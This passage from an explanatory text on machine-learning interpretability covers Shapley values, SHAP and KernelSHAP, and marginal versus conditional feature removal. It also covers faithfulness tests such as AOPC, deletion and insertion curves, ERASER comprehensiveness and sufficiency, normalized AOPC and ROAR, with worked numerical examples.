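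Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how Shapley values are related to Integrated Gradients. They divide each feature's move from baseline to input into many small steps, compute Shapley values with every step treated as a separate feature, and add up the values for each original feature. For a smooth function, the totals approach Integrated Gradients as the steps get smaller. Both methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry, so choosing between them requires another axiom. One candidate applies to functions that depend only on the sum of the features, and requires scores proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, which have the required ratio of five to one, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

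The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset of the features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. The nap review, with seven tokens, has 128 subsets, while the textbook's 66-token film review has about $7 \times 10^{19}$. Evaluating all the film review's subsets would take over two million years at a million model runs per second.

### SHAP and KernelSHAP

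Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values one of the most popular tools in the field. They observed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three earlier Shapley methods all explain an output with the same kind of formula,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i,$$

where each $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They then argued that only Shapley values have three properties. The scores and $\phi_0$ sum to the model's output. A feature missing from the input scores zero. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, its score does not fall.

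The proof that only Shapley values have all three properties had a gap. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample, a method that always adds the features in the same order. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), it gives the last feature a score of 1 and the others 0, yet it has all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that the Shapley values are unique once a symmetry condition is added.

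Lundberg and Lee call their scores SHAP values, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The comparison point $\phi_0$ is the model's average output over the data, so the scores account for the difference between this output and the average.

KernelSHAP is their way of estimating these scores for any model. It runs the same kind of regression as LIME but drops the selection of $K$ features and replaces the distance weights with

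$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that a least-squares fit over all subsets with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. For seven tokens, copies with one token present or one token missing have a weight of 1/7, while copies with three or four tokens present have a weight of 1/70. LIME's weights fall as a copy loses more of the original, but these weights are high at both extremes, where a single feature's effect is easiest to isolate. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty copy and the full input, which forces the linear model to match both outputs exactly and so restores completeness. On $\min(1, a + b)$, the two features are interchangeable and their attributions must total 1, so each gets one half.

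An exact fit of the regression still uses every subset of features, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of features. In practice KernelSHAP samples subsets, favouring those with high weights, so its scores are estimates. In tests on two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. Some models need no sampling. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference you get from its value minus its average.

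Lundberg and Lee also compared the scores with people's judgements. They asked 30 people to divide the credit for a sickness score of 2, given to a patient with both a fever and a cough. A patient with only one of these symptoms would score 5, and a patient with neither would score 0. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, whereas occlusion gives each −3, because removing one symptom raises the score to 5. This is evidence that people find the Shapley division natural, but it doesn't show that the division describes a neural network accurately.

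### What replaces an absent feature

Few models can run with part of the input missing, so a method has to put something in a removed feature's place. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, catalogue how 26 methods deal with this. Some set features to zero. Others blur parts of an image, which can leave something as large as a mountain visible, or train a separate model for each set of features. Most of the debate about Shapley values concerns these three options:

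| Replacement | $v(S)$ | Removing the first "Great" from "Great movie for a great nap!" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value $r$ | $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ | Put a "mask" token in its place |
| Marginal draw, which ignores the features still present | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | Put in the first word of a random review |
| Conditional draw, which depends on the features still present | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Put in a word that fits the rest, perhaps "Good" |

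Here $\bar S$ is the set of absent features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. Marginal draws are also called "interventional", and conditional draws "observational".

A fixed value takes the least compute because each subset needs only one run. It also lets the analyst tailor the comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the applicant's age, age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. But often no single value is clearly right, and averaging over draws from the data avoids picking one.

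The two kinds of draw can give different answers even for a very simple model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider two features that are each 0 or 1, with equal probability, and always have the same value. The model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the values of $v(S)$ and the resulting Shapley values are:

| | Fixed value of 0 | Marginal draw | Conditional draw |
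|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature present | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_1$ present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ present | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of $x_1$** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Score of $x_2$** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The difference comes from the row where only $x_2$ is present. There, a marginal draw for $x_1$ is 0 half the time, while a conditional draw is always 1 because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$. Conditional draws therefore give $x_2$ half the credit, even though the model ignores it. Janzing and colleagues explain that this does not violate the dummy axiom, because Shapley's axioms apply to $v$, which does depend on $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional draws are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

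The name "SHAP" is used for both approaches. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional draws, but these are hard to compute, so KernelSHAP assumes the features are independent and approximates them with marginal draws. In the example above, $x_2$ gets a score of 0.25 under the definition and zero from KernelSHAP.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is itself the right quantity. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however income and age are related in the world. To find the effect of one input, one sets it by hand and leaves the others unchanged, so what can be inferred from the known inputs about the missing ones is irrelevant. In their experiments on linear models, the marginal scores came closer to the correct ones. But they defined the correct score as the feature's weight times its distance from its average,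 which is already the marginal score for a linear model.

Covert and colleagues defend conditional draws by arguing that removing a feature means losing information. If a model gives the probability of a disease from ten test results, its output with only three results should be the probability given those three. They argue that only conditional averaging is consistent with the axioms of probability. Conditional averaging also avoids impossible inputs. In the example with two equal features, a marginal draw can produce $x_1 = 0$ with $x_2 = 1$, a combination that never occurs, and the model's output on such an input may mean little.

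These arguments address different questions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose choosing between the two sides based on purpose, and present an experiment to support each.

To test explanations meant to be faithful to the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict default from loan data. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and, in that order, set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates a use for marginal scores more than it tests whether they are correct.

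The experiment on explaining the data used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A Lasso model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so it can miss genes that matter. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores, because the conditional scores gave credit to genes the model had left out.

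Chen and colleagues then replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that tends to keep correlated features together, and found that marginal scores did about as well as conditional scores had done with Lasso. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. These results weakened their own case, because a biologist who wants to learn about genes may do better to change the model than the attribution method.

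The sharpest disagreement is over audits for discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor who uses conditional scores may conclude that a model relies on a forbidden feature when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues see the same behaviour as useful, since a model can discriminate through features that stand in for the forbidden one. In their example, a model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional method gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs. Both points are correct, so an auditor cannot tell from a conditional score whether the model uses a feature or something correlated with it. Chen and colleagues concede that one can also find such substitutes by checking correlations directly.

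Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. The obvious method is to average the model's output over the training examples that match the input on the features in $S$. But if every value in the input is unique, as precise measurements often are, no other example matches it on even one feature. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all the credit, so after averaging over orders every feature has the same score, whatever the model does. Counting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be. In a diabetes model that used three of its ten features, Sundararajan and Najmi found that this kind of estimate also gave credit to the other seven.

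Researchers have since improved the estimates, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes them with large pretrained models for tables. It calls the conditional version standard, but *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant. The latter description fits the software, since recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, compute marginal scores by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

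The marginal version is better for showing what a model relied on, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for most explanations of models. Its weakness is that it creates impossible inputs. This wouldn't happen if the features were independent, so they suggest rebuilding models around independent factors. That may be feasible for a table of measurements, but the words of a sentence constrain one another, and replacing "great" with a random word will often produce a sentence that nobody would write.

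## Faithfulness and the tests that delete or keep features

The axioms do not settle which attribution method to use, so researchers also compare methods by experiment. This requires a measure of faithfulness, or how well an attribution reflects what the model relied on. Most measures involve removing the features that an attribution scores highest, or keeping only those features, then running the model again and recording how much its output changes.

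### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Suppose an image classifier learned from horse photographs that mostly carried one photographer's watermark, and now recognises horses by it. A map that highlights the horse is plausible but unfaithful. Most people would probably find a map that highlights the watermark less convincing, but it is faithful and is the only one of the two that reveals the fault.

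Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

They conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, since people who knew what the model relied on would not need an explanation. Human annotations have the same weakness because they record what the model should have used. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make this point about tests that compare a map with a box that a person drew around the object. If a classifier recognised a car partly by the road under it, a map that correctly highlighted the road would score lower. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization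 of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, note that a good map may even highlight blank pixels, since a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 in lacking strokes on the left.

An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users could tell when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the output.

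Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that different papers may call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity, which is also a common synonym for faithfulness. They use robustness to mean how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly robust but almost always unfaithful.

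### What takes the place of a right answer

In a linear model, the correct score for each feature is known because it is the feature's weight times its value. A neural network has no known correct scores, because its developers choose how it learns but not which words or pixels it relies on. The tests therefore assume that removing features that mattered should change the output more than removing features that did not.

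Jacovi and Goldberg trace this premise to what they call the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They do not endorse it, and it fails on the running example, $\min(1, a + b)$ at (1, 1), where removing either feature alone doesn't change the output. Removing several features in sequence reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

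They also argue for measuring how faithful a method is, for a given model and task or a given kind of input, rather than judging it simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input where it fails.

Every test needs a way to remove features, called a removal operator. The options are much the same as for Shapley values, and so is the risk of creating inputs unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers try to reduce this risk by retraining the model or removing features only partially.

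### Region perturbation and AOPC

A deletion test removes the highest-scored features first and measures how far the target score falls. Samek and colleagues developed one for images, called region perturbation:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the pixels of the top square with random values, run the classifier and record the target score.
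3. Do the same to the next square, leaving the earlier ones scrambled, and continue for $L$ squares.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the result is the area over the perturbation curve,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big],$$

averaged over many images. Higher is better. A ranking that puts the important squares first makes the target score fall early, and the early fall counts again at every later step.

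Suppose a classifier's input has three features, A, B and C, and its confidence in the predicted class depends on which of them are present:

| Features present | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.60 |
| A | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 |
| None | 0.35 |

If one attribution method ranks the features A, B, C, removing them in that order lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35. These are drops of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.55 from the original confidence, with a mean of 0.45. If another method ranks them C, B, A, the confidence falls to 0.85, 0.55 and 0.35, and the drops of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.55 have a mean of about 0.32. Both sequences end at the same empty input, so the first ranking scores higher only because the confidence falls earlier.

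These averages leave out the step at which nothing has been removed. The formula of Samek and colleagues includes it as the $k = 0$ term. This term adds nothing to the sum but raises the divisor from 3 to 4, so the two results become 0.34 and 0.24. Their order stays the same, but scores from the two definitions are not directly comparable, especially when there are few steps.

Samek and colleagues compared three attribution methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections. They replaced the top 100 squares, about 16% of each image, with random values and averaged the results over ten repeats. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution, a method from Zeiler and Fergus that works backwards from the output to a pattern of pixels, came second. Saliency maps came last, and on one collection they did worse than a random ranking. Samek and colleagues suggest that this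 was because the classifier had been trained on a different collection, which made its gradients unreliable.

Bach, who had introduced LRP, and his co-authors argue that the test does not favour LRP, because it makes no use of LRP's conservation rule. The result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it looks, since a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas the test scrambles whole squares.

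### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed a pair of tests along with RISE, an attribution method that covers an image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. Their deletion test removes pixels from the highest-scored to the lowest until none are left. If $h_k$ is the probability of the class after step $k$ of $n$, the result is the area under the curve,

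$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{h_{k-1} + h_k}{2}.$$

Lower is better here, because this is the area under the curve rather than over it.

The insertion test is a retention test, which keeps only the highest-scored features and measures how much of the target score remains. It starts from an image with no useful detail and restores the pixels in order, from highest-scored to lowest. It uses the same formula, but a higher result is better, because the probability recovers quickly when the ranking is good.

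The two tests use different removal operators. Deletion sets pixels to a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often infer what was in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because pixels restored onto a plain background could form a misleading shape. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region might be classified as a balloon. They also report that every method scored higher with the blurred start.

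They tested four methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are the results for ResNet50, one of their two image classifiers:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at an inner layer | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |

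The order is the same on both tests, and it was the same for the other classifier, VGG16. The two tests could have disagreed. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It recommends deletion because that test starts from the original image, so the first inputs are close to it, although the paper's own attribution method also does best on deletion.

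### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the most common tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let $R$ be the set of tokens that an explanation picks out, $x \setminus R$ the text without them and $x_R$ those tokens alone. With $f$ as the probability of the predicted class,

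$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R).$$

Comprehensiveness is a deletion test. It measures how much the output's probability falls when the tokens marked as important are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is a retention test. Despite its name, lower is better, because it measures how much probability is lost when only those tokens remain. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the output became more probable without the tokens that supposedly drove it.

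An attribution gives every token a score, so the analyst has to decide how many tokens to include in $R$. DeYoung and colleagues suggest the average number that people marked in that dataset. They also compute both measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They include the step with nothing removed, as Samek and colleagues do, so they divide by six. Enguehard's earlier test, which masked the 20% of words with the highest scores, measured comprehensiveness at a single threshold.

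The three-feature example gives these results for the two rankings, with the same removal operator throughout:

| Test | Better | A, B, C | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, without the zero-removal step | Higher | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Area under the deletion curve | Lower | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Area under the insertion curve | Higher | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | Higher | 0.30 | 0.05 |
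| Sufficiency of the top feature | Lower | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The deletion and insertion areas swap because the second ranking is the reverse of the first. Restoring A, then B, then C produces the same inputs as removing C, then B, then A, but in the opposite order.

DeYoung and colleagues used the benchmark to compare faithfulness with plausibility. One of the methods they tested was attention, which takes its scores from the weights a network uses when it combines information from different tokens. They measured plausibility by how well the highest-scored tokens matched the ones people had marked. For film reviews, they found:

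| Scores from | Match with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched what people had marked better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME did better on both faithfulness tests on all seven. Choosing between the two methods by their agreement with human markings would therefore often have meant choosing the one that did worse on the faithfulness tests. LIME had some advantage, though, because it fits its scores to the classifier's outputs on texts with words removed, and the tests also remove words.

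Removing tokens at random lowered the probability by 0.058 on average, so a comprehensiveness of 0.06 on these reviews would be no evidence of faithfulness.

### Infidelity and sensitivity-n

The tests so far depend only on the order of the scores, so scores of 100, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would give the same result as 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests the sizes. It compares the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

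$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input and $\phi^{\top} I$ multiplies each score by the change in its feature and adds the products. Lower is better, and zero means that every prediction was exact. If each feature is a switch, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, $\phi^{\top} I$ is just the sum of the removed features' scores.

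In the three-feature example, removing A, B or C alone lowers the confidence by 0.30, 0.20 or 0.05, respectively. If the attribution scores equal these drops and the test removes one feature at a time, infidelity is zero. Doubling all three scores leaves every result in the earlier table unchanged but raises infidelity to 0.044.

The result depends heavily on the distribution of $I$, which the analyst has to choose. When the test removes one feature at a time, it measures only how far an attribution is from occlusion, so occlusion scores always get a perfect result. When it removes two at a time, the same scores predict drops of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25, while the real drops are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35, which gives an infidelity of 0.004.

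Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, is a stricter requirement. It has no connection with the sensitivity axiom, despite the name. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S).$$

When $n = 1$, only occlusion scores meet the requirement. When $n$ equals the number of features, the requirement is completeness. The scores 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 meet it for $n = 1$ and $n = 3$ but not for $n = 2$. A failure may be due to the model rather than the attribution, since no scores for $\min(1, a + b)$ at (1, 1) can meet the requirement for both $n = 1$ and $n = 2$.

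A less strict version, which Bhatt and colleagues call faithfulness correlation, draws random sets of $n$ features and correlates the sum of their scores with the drop in output when those features are removed. The best possible correlation is 1, and the three-feature example reaches 0.997 for $n = 2$. Doubling the scores would not change the correlation, so this test checks only their relative sizes.

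An attribution can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features for which a different attribution scores best on each of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Comparing scores across models

Researchers often want to know whether explanations are more faithful for one model than for another, for instance to see whether a new training method makes models easier to explain. Raw deletion and insertion scores cannot show this, because a classifier that is more confident throughout would have larger areas on both tests even if the attributions were equally good. RISE had a larger insertion area on ResNet50 than on VGG16 (0.727 against 0.666), which is better, but also a larger deletion area (0.108 against 0.098), which is worse. Petsiuk and colleagues described the ResNet50 results as better, reasoning that ResNet50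 is the better classifier, but only the insertion score was better.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use small models to show that the problem is general. They remove every feature in turn and leave out the zero-removal step. They define comprehensiveness as the AOPC for removing the highest-scored features first, and sufficiency as the AOPC for removing the lowest-scored first. Lower sufficiency is still better, because this order keeps the highest-scored features in place longest. The best possible comprehensiveness is therefore the highest AOPC that any ordering can reach, and the best possible sufficiency is the lowest.

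Their four models each take four features that are 0 or 1. With all four present the output is 1, and with none it is 0. An exhaustive search over the orderings gives these limits:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
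| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are linear, so their correct attributions are known. A perfect attribution gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on a single feature. A training method that made a model depend on fewer words would also raise its score without making any attribution more faithful.

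The other two models differ in how they combine features. In the "or" model, removing one feature of a pair has no effect until the other is removed too, whereas in the "and" model, removing either one is enough to change the output. As a result, the worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65, higher than the 0.60 of the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score between the two limits for the same model and input:

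$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

The best possible comprehensiveness is now 1 for every model, and the best possible sufficiency is 0. In the three-feature example, A, B, C is the best of the six orderings for comprehensiveness and C, B, A is the worst, so they score 1 and 0. The ordering A, C, B has a normalised score of 0.75, although its raw score of 0.417 is close to the best ordering's 0.45.

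Finding the limits is hard because even twelve features have about 479 million orderings, and the number grows faster than exponentially. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orderings one feature at a time and keeps only the $B$ most promising at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model for $N$ features, compared with $N$ for ordinary AOPC. With $B = 5$, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on one data-centre GPU, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. On short texts, the rankings were nearly identical to those from the exhaustive search.

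Edin and colleagues then tested eight attribution methods on five datasets and twelve text classifiers, all built on models from 2018 and 2019. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a raw comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second. They found eleven published studies that had compared raw scores across models, and they argue that the conclusions may need to be re-examined.

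To see how much normalisation matters, they ranked the models and the attribution methods with raw and with normalised scores, and measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order:

| Dataset (longer texts) | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
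| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Model rankings changed more than method rankings in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the order of the models did not change. The low figure of 0.25 for AG News is weaker evidence than it seems, because only three of the classifiers were trained for that task, and swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

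It makes sense that the rankings of methods were more stable. For one model and one input, normalisation subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same positive number, so the order cannot change. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because dividing by the range gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. Someone choosing an attribution method for a single model can therefore usually skip the extra computation.

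Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier, although both had been trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the simplifying assumptions of attribution methods, such as that features act independently, fit the RoBERTa classifier less well, but they did not examine its internals to check.

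Normalisation also doesn't correct for the effects of the removal operator. Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with "mask" in most of their classifiers, but GPT-2 has no such token, so they used its end-of-text marker instead. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, as if it hardly mattered whether the most or the least important tokens were replaced first. They attribute this to the marker being so unusual in the middle of a sentence that it may change the output whichever token it replaces.

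## When deletion produces inputs the model never saw

GPT-2's results with the end-of-text marker illustrate a general objection to deletion tests. Removing features produces off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the model's training data. The model's output on such inputs can be erratic because training never corrected it there. The target score may therefore fall because the input is unusual, not because evidence was removed.

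In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with an average value, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on photographs altered in the same way. These reached 63.53%, only 13 points below the original accuracy, so most of the information was still in the altered photographs.

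That supports the first two steps, but Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute the third. They point out that, for a given trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the drop in output. Training on such inputs might have made the drop smaller, but it would also have produced a different model.

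One objection to deletion is that people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from data, but the output on an input unlike the training data also depends on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone "mask" token, which never appears in the sentiment data. Every occlusion score for this classifier is the output on the original word minus the output on that token, and no labelled example taught the model what the second output should be. Faithfulness tests use the same subtraction, so they have the same problem.

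### Retraining without the top features

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored pixels with an average value. Do this separately for the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. For each percentage, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
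4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

Lower accuracy is better, because it means the attribution found pixels that the new network needed. The new network was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy.

On three collections of photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that discards negative signals during backpropagation) all did worse than a random ranking at every percentage. Without retraining, the same methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, but two of its variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

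Squaring the scores, even without noisy copies, brought the basic methods slightly above random. Squaring changes the order of the scores only by moving strongly negative ones towards the top, so the basic methods probably failed in part because ROAR had ranked the evidence against a class last.

### What the retrained network measures

*EvalAttAI* (2023) objects that retraining changes the model's parameters, so ROAR no longer tests the attribution on the model it explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

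The result is harder to interpret when accuracy does not fall. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the model uses only one of two identical features, so a perfect attribution gives that feature all the credit. But when that feature is removed, the retrained network learns from the other one and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing many percentages of removed features, since accuracy should drop sharply when the last copy is removed.

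They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain $z$. The number $\eta$ is a random disturbance that all 16 features share, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is separate noise in each. Hooker and colleagues tried the worst possible ranking, with the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until all twelve were gone.

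They take this as a success for ROAR, but the formula suggests another reading. The disturbance is about ten times as large as the signal. A linear model can use the twelve features to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four, so it will generally give them weight. The test without retraining correctly showed that the original model relied on the twelve features, and ROAR correctly showed which features a new model would need. Chen and colleagues drew the same distinction for Shapley values, between being true to the model and true to the data.

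ROAR results also depend on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds. Neither choice uses any information about the model, yet accuracy after retraining differed enormously:

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
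| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A rectangle can cover a whole bird, while scattered pixels leave neighbours that show much the same thing.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model. Blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR with a different removal procedure, had the same bias toward blurred maps.

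This casts doubt on the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two best methods in the original experiment. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Part of the lead may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions. Shape is a weaker explanation for why gradients did worse than a random ranking, because a random ranking scatters the removed pixels as much as any method could.

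### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues train the model to handle missing tokens before explaining it. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. An analyst can then test individual explanations of the model people will use, whereas ROAR can only score an attribution method over a whole dataset. The extra training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points.

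They also compared five removal operators on ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Each operator removed the same random tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the operator. Hiding tokens from the network's attention layers and replacing them with "mask" did best. Setting embeddings to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than "mask". Deleting the tokens outright was also worse than the best operator, by up to 4.72 points for RoBERTa on film reviews. Training the classifiers on incomplete texts almost eliminated the differences.

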